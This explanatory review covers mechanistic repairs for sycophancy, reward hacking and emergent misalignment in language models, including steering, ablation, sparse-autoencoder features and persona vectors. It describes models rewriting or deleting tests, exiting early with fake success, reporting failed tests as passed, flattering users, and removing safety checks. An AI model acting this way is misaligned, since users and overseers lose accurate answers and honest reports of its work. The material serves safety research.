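# Mechanistic fixes for sycophancy and reward hacking in production-scale language models

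## What a mechanistic fix is, and where the flaws come from

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers build it in stages. Pre-training teaches the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue any document but does not consistently answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate curated pairs of instructions and responses. Developers then train the model on feedback. Preference training makes answers that people chose over an alternative more likely. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model attempts a task such as a programming exercise, software tests score the attempt, and training makes the kind of attempt that passes more likely. Everything after pre-training is called post-training.

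This process leaves flaws that developers didn't intend. Models flatter users, and they cheat on tasks in ways that still earn reward. In a mechanistic fix, researchers try to repair such a flaw by finding the pattern in the network's internal numbers that accompanies the bad behaviour, then changing that pattern. The alternative, blind retraining, changes the data, prompts or rewards without using the internal numbers.

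### Three flaws and the training that produces them

Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a user when the facts or the user's interests call for something else. For example, a model might go along with a user who says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) found that, across twelve open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), the same small set of components carried a signal for "this is false" whether the model was judging a claim on its own or agreeing with a user who believed it. This suggests that in at least some cases of sycophancy, the model already has the information needed for the honest answer, which makes an internal repair conceivable.

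The usual account blames preference training: people like agreement, so a model trained on their choices learns to agree. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Under light training pressure, the change in how often the model endorses a false belief is roughly

$$\beta \cdot \mathrm{Cov}(A, r),$$

where $A$ is 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it does not, $r$ is the answer's reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the training, and the covariance runs over the answers the model would have given beforehand. If agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections, sycophancy rises. But if the earlier model never agrees with the false belief, the covariance is zero and there is nothing to amplify.

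Preference training has a lot of existing sycophancy to amplify, according to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports three sycophancy tests on copies of three open models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, saved at each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy. Every base model tested already shifted towards a wrong answer that the prompt attributed to somebody, and shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable source. Dropping a correct answer when the user merely objects was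 largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained one.

The two studies' results conflict on that last point. In Yang and colleagues' pushback test, base models gave way more often than their fine-tuned versions (78.4% against 60.5% for OLMo 3). Much of the gap between the studies probably comes from the kind of pushback they used. Yang and colleagues escalated to arguments and citations, while Yao and colleagues' objection offered neither a reason nor an alternative answer. Every stage of training seems to contribute to sycophancy, and a badly chosen reward can make it worse late in the process. For example, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names a thumbs-up signal as a likely contributor to a flattering update of GPT-4o.

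Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developer did not intend. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives two files, one for its solution and one containing the test. It can do the arithmetic or rewrite the test so that the test always passes. An attempt counts as a hack exactly when the test passes ($R_{\text{proxy}} = 1$) and the arithmetic is wrong ($R_{\text{true}} = 0$).

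Reward hacking arises mainly in reinforcement learning, where a model can be rewarded for passing a faulty check, but the tendency can come from earlier training. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight released models directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The team then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Several of them now learned to cheat, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated on 96% of problems. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero throughout, for unknown reasons.

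Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example. In one experiment in *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user then asked for ten ideas for making money quickly, the model listed robbing a bank first. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same model on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to security, up from 0%. Fine-tuning of this kind is the usual trigger, but OpenAI also produced the effect by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Betley and colleagues found it in a base model too, so it does not depend on prior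 assistant training.

### Activations, directions, probes and features

The model passes every token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents the token as a list of numbers called the activation, which has 8,192 numbers in Llama-3.3-70B. Most researchers read the activation from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

An activation is also a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many concepts turn out to correspond roughly to a direction in that space: a fixed vector such that activations lie further along it when the concept is present. The standard way to find one is contrastive. Collect $N$ examples that show the behaviour, with activations $a_i^+$, and $N$ matching examples that do not, with activations $a_i^-$. The direction is the mean of the first set minus the mean of the second:

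$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right)$$

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) used pairs of multiple-choice prompts that differed only in the answer letter at the end, so that whatever the two prompts shared would cancel out.

The weak point of the method is that any other difference between the two sets of examples also stays in the direction. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) computed one direction for moments when a coding agent decides to cheat and another for moments when it explicitly declines to. The two directions partly overlapped (cosine similarity 0.35, where 0 means unrelated and 1 identical). Both kinds of moment tend to come near the end of the reasoning, when the model is about to act, so the cheating direction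 alone would partly have represented being about to finish. They subtracted one direction from the other to remove the overlap.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a behaviour or concept from activations. An accurate probe proves that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) examines this difference in a harmless behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B responded to 42 of 100 mildly awkward requests with a clarifying question instead of an answer. A probe on the activation just before the reply began predicted which response it would give with 87% balanced accuracy, where guessing gets 50%. A probe on a one-billion-parameter model, which had written none of those replies, got 72% from the same prompts, so the wording of the requests accounted for much of the first probe's score.

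Intervening settled it. Pushing activations along the direction raised the rate of clarifying questions from 40% to 86%, and pushing the other way took it to zero. Removing the direction cut the rate by more than half, while removing a random direction did next to nothing. (A probe's own weights form a direction as well, and *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) describes steering with exactly that.)

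Contrastive directions and probes both require somebody to know in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network, which researchers train to rebuild each activation out of a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a direction called a feature, and $f_i$ is the strength of that feature. On any given token, nearly all of the strengths are zero. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts on which it is strongest. OpenAI found one in GPT-4o that is strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters and becomes more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. It is a misaligned-persona feature, meaning that it represents a bad character and its strength affects emergent misalignment.

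### Three ways to edit an activation

Activation steering means changing a model's activations along a direction while it runs, to change its behaviour. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is the version in which the direction comes from the contrastive formula and is simply added to the activations.

Two-entry activations are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose activations average (5, 4) on sycophantic examples and (2, 0) on honest ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction $v$ = (0.6, 0.8) with length one. The projection $h \cdot v$, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, measures how far an activation $h$ lies along $v$. The sycophantic average projects to 6.2 and the honest one to 1.2. A token with activation (4, 2) projects to 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4, between the two averages. For comparison, the last column of the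 table shows the same edits on a second, non-sycophantic token.

| Edit | Rule | Token at (4, 2), projection 4 | Token at (1, 0.5), projection 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, with $s = -3$ | $h + s\,v$ | (2.2, −0.4), projection 1 | (−0.8, −1.9), projection −2 |
| Ablation | $h - (h \cdot v)\,v$ | (1.6, −1.2), projection 0 | (0.4, −0.3), projection 0 |
| Capping, with $\tau = 3$ | $h - \max(0,\; h \cdot v - \tau)\,v$ | (3.4, 1.2), projection 3 | no change |

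Addition moves every token by the same amount, which brings the suspicious token close to the honest average but moves the innocent one far past it. Ablation sets the component along the direction to zero, whatever its size, even though honest examples are at 1.2 here. It also has to be repeated through the network, because later layers can write the component back in, so Jalal-Kamali applied it at all 80 layers of Llama. Capping changes only tokens above the threshold $\tau$, which makes it the gentlest of the three in this example. But someone has to choose the threshold, and anything harmful below it gets through.

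Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) introduced capping in *The Assistant Axis*, using a minimum instead of a maximum (Meek and colleagues call this version a floor). Their direction separates a model's default assistant character from other characters it can play. They kept the projection from falling below the 25th percentile of projections measured over a large set of sample conversations, and had to do this at 8 or 16 neighbouring layers at once to see a useful effect. Harmful replies to prompts that lure the model into a bad role fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on four capability benchmarks.

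Researchers can make the same edits during training. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), ablating a small set of directions throughout fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, whereas ablating a random set of the same size left it at 27.5%.

### Planted, learned in a test environment, or natural

How much people know about a flaw they are repairing depends on where it came from. A planted flaw is one that researchers put into a model on purpose, usually by fine-tuning, and a model with such a flaw is called a model organism. The insecure-code model of Betley and colleagues is a typical example. Its makers have the exact training data that caused the problem and a copy of the model from before fine-tuning.

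A flaw learned in a test environment is one that the model finds by itself while training in an environment that researchers left exploitable. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on programming problems, where most of the reward came from passing all the tests and the models had permission to overwrite the test function. Both models learned to overwrite it, though no prompt told them to. Wu and Tang acknowledge that production systems are not usually set up this way, and that removing the permission would generally be simpler than an internal repair.

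A natural flaw is one that arises unintentionally in a developer's ordinary training of a model. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes coding agents that passed bug-fixing tasks by downloading a later version of the software that already contained the fix. Other known tricks include deleting the tests and exiting early with a success code, both listed in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026). *Avalon-M1* (2026) gives a sense of the problem's scale. During a single reinforcement learning run, its developers merged 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training environments, some of which had been leaking the answers.

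Many studies fit none of these neatly, because some parts of a study can be natural while others are artificial. Meek and colleagues studied a natural tendency to cheat in Qwen3.5-27B, a released model that they had not trained to cheat, but they used artificial tasks whose tests had deliberate errors, so that only cheating could pass them. The model cheated successfully in 42 of 103 transcripts, which is weak evidence of how it behaves when the tests work. In *Countdown-Code* the loophole was deliberate, but o4-mini produced the cheating in the fine-tuning data unprompted. Those examples survived a standard quality filter, which kept any solution that passed the test. Later in the same paper, Khalifa and colleagues planted the flaw by setting the share of cheating examples by hand, at 5, 10 and 20%.

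Sycophancy research has a similar problem. The flattery in a released chat model arises naturally, but researchers often find its direction using multiple-choice questions written for the purpose. The resulting direction can match the model's behavior on those questions better than it matches the natural flattery.

### Retraining without looking inside

Developers have several alternatives to a mechanistic fix that seem easier. The simplest is rollback, where the developer replaces the faulty version with the previous one, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Rollback works only if a good earlier version exists, and it loses the update's other improvements.

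Another is fine-tuning on good examples. OpenAI fine-tuned a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce measured misalignment to 0%. Any internal repair of a planted flaw has to compete with this method, which takes very little effort.

Penalties discourage bad outputs by lowering their reward. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the minimum deduction for agreeing with a false belief needed to stop preference training from making the model more sycophantic. For reward hacking, the penalty usually relies on a second model that reads each attempt and flags cheating.

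Inoculation prompting is unusual because it asks for the bad behaviour during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add this request to the training prompts and leave it out when the model is deployed. A model that cheats because the prompt told it to is following instructions, so it should learn less of a general habit of cheating. In four settings, this reduced the unwanted behaviour while largely preserving the skills being taught. A control experiment by Betley and colleagues is consistent with this. Training on insecure code did not produce similar misalignment when the user in the training data explicitly asked for such code, for example for teaching purposes.

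All of these leave developers not knowing what changed inside the model. Pandey trained two models against sycophancy and cut it by 93% in one and 46% in the other. After training, the internal signal for a false statement still carried over between tasks as well as before. Whether this is a problem depends on whether the sycophancy returns.

### Six questions to ask of a repair

1. How far did the flaw fall? The comparison should include an edit of the same size in a random direction, since any large disturbance can change behaviour.
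2. Did the repair remove only the flaw? A model steered away from sycophancy might simply disagree more, even with users who are right. *Breaking Bad* (2026) has an uglier case: researchers steered a coding agent away from a direction they call "task badness", a push that in moderation reduces cheating, and at high doses the agent began reporting failed tests as passed.
3. What capability did the model lose? Researchers usually check this with standard benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics or coding, run before and after the repair.
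4. Did the effect carry over to new settings? In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1 models that had received inoculation prompting still gave misaligned answers under some harmless-looking system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation).
5. Did it last through further training? Developers update models constantly, and an edit that depends on a fixed direction fails if the direction moves. Wu and Tang found almost no movement, with cosine similarities of at least 0.99 before and after reinforcement learning, but only in models of 3 and 4 billion parameters.
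6. Did it beat prompting or blind retraining? Meek and colleagues gave their coding agent a written list of principles against cheating, and found that this worked well too. They expect such instructions to lose force over long tasks, where an internal edit would keep acting on every token.

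## Repairs of flaws planted by fine-tuning

Mechanistic fixes are most likely to work on planted flaws, because researchers have the training data and the model from before fine-tuning, and can produce more faulty copies to repeat a test. A repair that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a flaw of unknown origin. The most detailed results come from OpenAI's paper on the misaligned-persona feature, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025).

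### How OpenAI found the feature

To create misaligned models, Wang and colleagues first had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They made similar datasets of secure and insecure code. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers.

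The researchers gave each fine-tuned copy of GPT-4o 44 open-ended prompts, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the replies. A reply counted as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. The original GPT-4o had a misalignment score of 0%, and copies trained on correct answers stayed aligned. Training on wrong advice about mathematics, science, health or cars raised the score to between 56% and 71%, and training on insecure code raised it to 20%. Subtly wrong answers raised the score slightly more on average than obviously wrong ones. This may be partly because absurd training data produced more absurd replies, which the grader counted as incoherent instead of misaligned.

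The next step, called model diffing, is a comparison of activations before and after fine-tuning. The team trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, because they expected the concepts behind such a broad change to form during pre-training. They ran the 44 prompts through the original model and through a misaligned copy, and for each feature $i$ they computed

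$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{before}},$$

where $\bar f_i$ is the feature's average strength over the prompts. They averaged this difference over nine misaligned copies, ranked the features by it, and kept the top 1,000. The misaligned-persona feature, which the paper calls the "toxic persona", came tenth.

A feature can grow stronger after fine-tuning without affecting the replies, so the team tested each of the 1,000 features by adding its direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o. They took the 40 features that produced the most misalignment and tried each at fifteen strengths, keeping the highest strength at which no more than 10% of replies were incoherent. They then studied the ten most effective features in detail.

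Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona feature raised its misalignment score from 0% to 57%, about as much as training on bad advice did. Three sarcasm features came next, at 43%, 38% and 23%, and none of the other six got above 15%. Steering towards the toxic persona made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering towards one of the sarcasm features made it state more falsehoods.

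These ten scored best in a large search, and the team chose and scored them on the same 44 prompts, so the exact figures probably overstate the method's effect a little. That can't explain a jump from 0% to 57%, though. There is also separate evidence that the feature represents a kind of character. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) ask the model to play somebody without scruples. The feature was stronger on a randomly chosen jailbreak of this kind than on a random ordinary instruction 96% of the time, and stronger than on a random jailbreak that used another trick 93% of the time.

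The paper partly explains why fine-tuning on bad car advice would strengthen a toxic persona. Fine-tuning changes a model to lower its loss, a measure of how improbable the training answers are under the model. When Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona, without any training, its loss fell on every set of wrong advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Strengthening the persona is therefore an easy way for fine-tuning to make bad advice more probable. Because the persona is not confined to cars, the model also becomes worse on other subjects.

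### Steering the misaligned copies back

Adding the direction causes misalignment, and subtracting it repaired misaligned copies to varying degrees. OpenAI reports almost complete suppression in the copy trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. The insecure-code copy was less misaligned to begin with, scoring 20%, while copies trained on the advice datasets all scored around 60%. The team could not subtract more because they again limited incoherent replies to 10%. OpenAI compares adding a single vector to a "blunt instrument". When the vector was added strongly enough to make the original model misaligned, some replies broke off abruptly or stopped making sense.

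In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on four open-weight models and reported exact figures for the repair. They planted the flaws by fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, after which the models gave misaligned answers 17 to 35% of the time. They also improved the comparison by measuring each misaligned copy against a copy trained on good advice in the same subject, instead of against the original model. This cancels out features that grow stronger from any training on medical text, for example, and leaves the ones connected to the harm.

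The researchers read descriptions of the 200 features that had strengthened most in each model and the 200 that had weakened most, and picked 25 to 39 candidates per model. The strengthened features included ones for jailbreak characters, sarcasm and manipulation, and the weakened ones included refusing, empathy and being an assistant. About a fifth of the candidates caused misalignment when added to a well-behaved copy of the model. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3 27B, raised the share of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with 35% after fine-tuning.

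A candidate's place in the ranking did not correlate with its effect, so reading the descriptions helped find the effective features. (Latent attribution, a later OpenAI method, instead ranks features by their estimated effect on a particular output.) As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 random features from the same top-200 pool. In the three smaller models, these caused misalignment in at most 0.2% of answers on average, compared with 2 to 5% for the hand-picked candidates. The hand-picked averages are low because they include the many candidates that had no effect.

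To repair the models, they tried both subtracting harmful features and adding back good ones that fine-tuning had weakened. The table shows some of their best results on the copies trained on bad medical advice.

| Model | Feature | Edit | Misaligned answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | Subtract | 35.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | AI colonization briefing | Subtract | 35.0% | 4.2% |
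| Gemma 2 9B | Polite uncertainty markers | Add | 27.5% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Assistant role claims | Add | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Safety consent warning | Add | 20.7% | 2.5% |

Copies of these models trained on good medical advice gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time, so steering removed most of the flaw but not all of it. The repairs worked less evenly in other subjects. Subtracting the jailbreak persona from Gemma 3 reduced misalignment from 27% to 6% in the security copy, but only from 25% to 16% in the legal one. In both this study and OpenAI's, steering with a persona feature left a good deal of misalignment in models trained on bad legal advice.

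The feature that causes the most misalignment is not necessarily the best one to subtract when repairing a model. In Gemma 3, subtracting the AI colonization feature worked better than subtracting the jailbreak persona in two of the three subjects and nearly as well in the third. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the strongest harmful feature failed to repair the model across subjects. Vetter and colleagues suggest that subtraction works best when the feature causes misalignment in the same way as the fine-tuning did. OpenAI's search may therefore have a weakness, because it shortlisted features by how strongly they corrupted a good model and would have dropped early any feature that was poor at corrupting but good at repairing.

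Each result in the table comes from only 240 answers, so a single answer changes the rate by 0.4 points. Each is also the best of several steering strengths, so the repaired models would probably do somewhat worse on new questions. Steering left the models' existing incoherence unchanged. Both studies used incoherence as their main measure of side effects, but it is a weak test of capability because a model can write coherent text and still have become worse at mathematics.

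### The feature as an early warning

The toxic persona feature also predicts whether a model is misaligned. Among the GPT-4o copies that Wang and colleagues trained on correct and incorrect answers, the increase in this feature's activation separated the misaligned copies from the aligned ones without error. The strongest features could often separate them using activations from one prompt.

In a harder test, the team checked whether the feature could be used to detect misalignment before it appeared in the model's behaviour. They varied the share of incorrect examples in training sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice was wrong, or three quarters of the code was insecure. At 5% incorrect examples, the feature had already strengthened substantially but the misalignment score was still zero, so a developer who checked only the replies would have considered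 the training data safe.

The team still had a big advantage in this test because they knew what they were looking for. Their ranking relied on prompts written to bring out the bad behaviour, which the developer of an ordinary model may not have. So they repeated the ranking without those prompts, using only 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona feature came 58th out of 2.1 million, and the three main sarcasm features were also in the top 100. Somebody reading the list would probably have noticed them. But two of the ten features that affect misalignment weren't in the top 1,000. A researcher also still needs a test for the behaviour to prove that any of the features matters.

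### Retraining on good answers

OpenAI used 120 examples of secure code to retrain the copy of the model that had been fine-tuned on insecure code. This worked better than any of the internal repairs. Retraining on good health advice, which has nothing to do with code, worked nearly as well and left 0.5% of answers misaligned. OpenAI's team call this emergent re-alignment, because the good behaviour spreads from a narrow set of examples as the bad behaviour had.

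A developer seems to have little reason to steer a model with this kind of flaw instead of retraining it. Retraining took a few dozen steps, needed no SAE and adds nothing to the cost of running the model. Steering would have to continue on every token for as long as the model was in use, and it might still leave much of the problem in the advice-trained copies.

When Wang and colleagues repaired the insecure-code copy by retraining it on health advice, the toxic persona feature weakened but did not return to its original level. That copy was also more likely to write insecure code than the copy retrained on secure code. They suggest that examples from the original subject undo the earlier training more thoroughly, while examples from other subjects mostly stop its effects from spreading. By the main score, the repair was complete after 35 steps, but on a wider set of tests that included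 deception and invented facts, some behaviours took far longer to improve, and a few had not fully recovered after 180 steps.

They explicitly limit their claim of easy reversal to this type of misalignment. It came from a brief period of training at the very end, which a second brief period could undo.

### Persona vectors

OpenAI's method starts with a misaligned model and identifies what changed. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes the reverse approach, in which a user supplies the name of a trait, such as sycophancy, and a plain-language description of it. An automated pipeline then writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite, and computes a contrastive direction, called a persona vector, from the model's responses. The method requires neither handwritten examples nor an SAE.

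The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mainly with vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). Adding the sycophancy vector made the models flatter the user. The researchers could also use the vectors for monitoring. When they varied how strongly the system prompt encouraged or discouraged a trait, the strength of that trait's vector just before a response predicted how much of the trait the response would show.

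The researchers planted flaws by fine-tuning models on datasets designed to produce sycophancy, fabrication or evil behavior, and on others that simply contained errors, such as math problems with incorrect solutions. Models trained on the incorrect math showed increases in all three traits. Sycophancy can therefore be a side effect of training on errors, even when the data contains no examples of flattery.

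They first let training finish, then subtracted the vector whenever the model ran. This reversed the change in character but lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Anthropic had seen similar side effects in its earlier work on steering. These effects aren't surprising, since subtraction also shifts the activations of tokens that need no correction and alters any useful information that lies along the same direction.

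The team also used the vectors to search real conversations for harmful training data. They took LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and language models, and gave each response a score called the projection difference. It estimates how much training on that response would strengthen a trait, by comparing the response with what the model itself would have written:

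$$\left(a_{\text{data}} - a_{\text{model}}\right)\cdot v$$

Here $a_{\text{data}}$ is the average activation on the response in the dataset, $a_{\text{model}}$ is the average on the model's own response to the same prompt, and $v$ is the persona vector. They then fine-tuned separate models on the highest-scoring, lowest-scoring, and randomly selected responses. The responses that scored highest for sycophancy produced the most sycophantic models, and the lowest-scoring ones generally had the opposite effect.

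This remained true after another language model had removed every response that openly showed the trait, so the vector detected something that the other model had missed. For example, some requests for romantic or sexual role-play strengthened the sycophancy vector.

The conversations are real, but this is a test of prediction, not repair. The researchers still planted the flaw by selecting the worst responses and training on them. The result is more useful to a developer deciding which data to leave out before training the model.

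### Steering during fine-tuning

The second repair described in Anthropic's post is called preventative steering. The researchers add the persona vector for the unwanted trait while the model trains on the bad data, then stop adding it when training ends. The post compares this to a vaccine.

The numbers from the earlier steering example show why adding the sycophancy direction during training can work. In that example, honest activations projected to 1.2 along the direction and sycophantic ones to 6.2. Suppose that the training data consists of flattering answers, which the model predicts best when its activations are near 6.2. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the model's weights (the parameters that training adjusts) until they produced 6.2. But if the researchers add 5 along the direction at every step, the activations reach 6.2 without any change to the weights, and changing them would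 barely improve the predictions. Once the researchers stop adding 5, the activations return to 1.2.

In real models the amounts don't match as exactly, but the method still kept the models' behaviour good when they were trained on data that would otherwise have spoiled it, and their MMLU scores hardly fell. The method is much like inoculation prompting, but it uses a vector instead of an instruction.

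*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* describes a method in which researchers identify directions for concepts they don't want the model to rely on, then remove those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. The method doesn't change the training data or require examples of the situations in which the model might later misbehave. According to the summary of the results, models fine-tuned this way on insecure code learned to write it without becoming broadly misaligned.

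Preventative steering adds the unwanted direction $v$ during training and ablation removes it, but both reduce the pressure to strengthen it. Let $p$ be the projection of an activation $h$ onto $v$, and let $L$ be the training loss. Ordinary training changes $p$ whenever doing so lowers $L$. Ablation removes $p$, so the next layer receives the same activation whatever $p$ was. At that layer $\partial L / \partial p = 0$, so increasing $p$ does not lower the loss, and training has to fit the data in some other way. With preventative steering, the next layer receives $h + \alpha v$, so the slope of the loss is taken at $p + \alpha$ instead of at $p$. If $\alpha$ is large enough to reach the point where the loss levels off, that slope is also close to zero.

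Preventative steering requires a well-chosen $\alpha$, since too small a value leaves some of the pressure in place. Ablation has no such setting, but it prevents the model from using the concept during training, which is a problem if the task being taught requires it.

The ablation method has also worked on flaws unrelated to misaligned personas. An earlier version of the paper, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt et al., 2025), fine-tuned models on a task where gender was a misleading clue to the right answer. Ablating the relevant directions completely stopped the models from relying on gender. In a second task, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions, and the model had to learn which one to answer. The method succeeded in only 10 of 16 versions of this task. According to the later summary, the method can weaken a model's reliance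 on a misleading clue even when the clue is present in every training example, so that filtering the data would not help.

Both methods act before the flaw exists, so a developer has to suspect in advance which trait the model will learn from the data, then run the fine-tuning with the edit in place. Using them to fix a flaw in a finished model means training again from an earlier version.

### Where the persona features come from

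The persona account of emergent misalignment holds that a misaligned persona already exists in the model and that fine-tuning only brings it out. A feature found by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can't fully establish this, because the researchers picked it after seeing the damage. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* avoids this problem by taking the directions for its ablation experiment from a model that had not yet been made misaligned, so they cannot be a by-product of the misalignment. The paper also tested whether adding the same directions would cause misalignment, and used random directions as a control in both experiments.

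Vetter and colleagues looked for the origin of the features in pre-training data. The data used for their four models is not public, so they used a million web pages from a similar open collection. They ranked the pages by how strongly each of 23 harmful features responded to them. Many of the top pages were about villains in fiction, or about domination and abuse. The sarcasm features responded to mockery on almost any subject, often in blogs and political opinion pieces. Removing openly harmful pages from the pre-training data would therefore leave much of this material in.

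They then fine-tuned models on the pages themselves, expecting to produce misalignment. In 21 of 23 cases, training on a feature's top 1,000 pages strengthened that feature. But models trained on the pages rewritten as questions and answers, keeping most of the original wording, never became clearly misaligned. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model whose answers were incoherent 32% of the time.

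The outcome changed when GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers that used the pages only as inspiration. Gemma 3 then gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, with incoherence just under 10%. The misalignment rate was 4.0% when the answers were inspired by random pages, so the subject matter was responsible for a good part of the effect. But villainous subject matter was not enough without the form or style of a model's answer, and Vetter and colleagues could not tell which of those two was responsible. They raise the possibility that fine-tuning attaches a character the model already has to the role of assistant, instead of teaching it a new one.

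OpenAI's team had already found something similar when it fine-tuned GPT-4o on real human mistakes, including vulnerable code from public repositories and wrong math solutions. Some copies produced replies that the grader marked as misaligned, but those copies were also incoherent. Among the copies that passed the team's limits on incoherence, misalignment was below 1%. Correct human-written data had nearly the same effect as incorrect data, and the toxic persona feature barely responded to either. When the team had GPT-4o lightly reword one set of human-written code, the misalignment score fell from 2.0% to 0.5%, and incoherence fell from 8.1% to 3.3%. This suggests that the unfamiliar writing had disrupted the copies' output rather than given them a bad character.

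These results limit how far the persona repairs apply. In both studies, the planted flaws come from text that a language model wrote in the style of an assistant. Ordinary training can also introduce such flaws, because developers often fine-tune on answers from other models, which is how cheating got into the training data in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment. But when a flaw comes from people's errors, there may be no misaligned persona to remove.

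Switching on a single character may not fully explain even the planted flaws. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* compared several models fine-tuned on insecure code, including GPT-4o, with base models that were only playing toxic characters. The fine-tuned models' ratings clustered near the top of the scale, but those of the role-playing models and of copies trained on secure code did not. If fine-tuning had only switched on a toxic character, the fine-tuned and role-playing models should have responded alike. This is consistent with the steering results, since a feature can control much of the misalignment without accounting for everything that fine-tuning changed. It may also help explain why subtracting one feature often leaves some of the misalignment.

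### Reinforcement learning, reward hacking and unplanned flaws

Most of OpenAI's evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy bad answers word for word. In Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the reasoning model o3-mini received only a score that rewarded wrong answers, with none to copy, and still became broadly misaligned. The effect was larger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. In their written reasoning, the misaligned models sometimes took on another identity, such as a "bad boy persona", whereas the original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT.

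The o3-mini results are good evidence that emergent misalignment doesn't depend on imitation, but they aren't evidence about reward hacking, because the models did what the grader was built to reward rather than exploiting a loophole. All the feature-based repairs were on GPT-4o, so nobody tested whether steering would have fixed the o3-mini models.

A separate, preliminary experiment in the paper does deal with reward hacking. The team trained a model from the o3-mini family on programming tasks with a grader that did not detect changes to the tests. By the end of training, the model cheated about 80% of the time. A copy trained with a stricter grader almost never cheated. The team also fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of such cheating.

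Both cheating models scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment, but they became more deceptive in narrower ways. They were more likely to give confident answers to questions that required tools they didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of another goal. The toxic persona feature was stronger in the GPT-4o version than in a comparable model that had not learned to cheat, though weaker than in the copies trained on bad advice. The feature might therefore have served as a warning even though the main behavioural test detected no misalignment.

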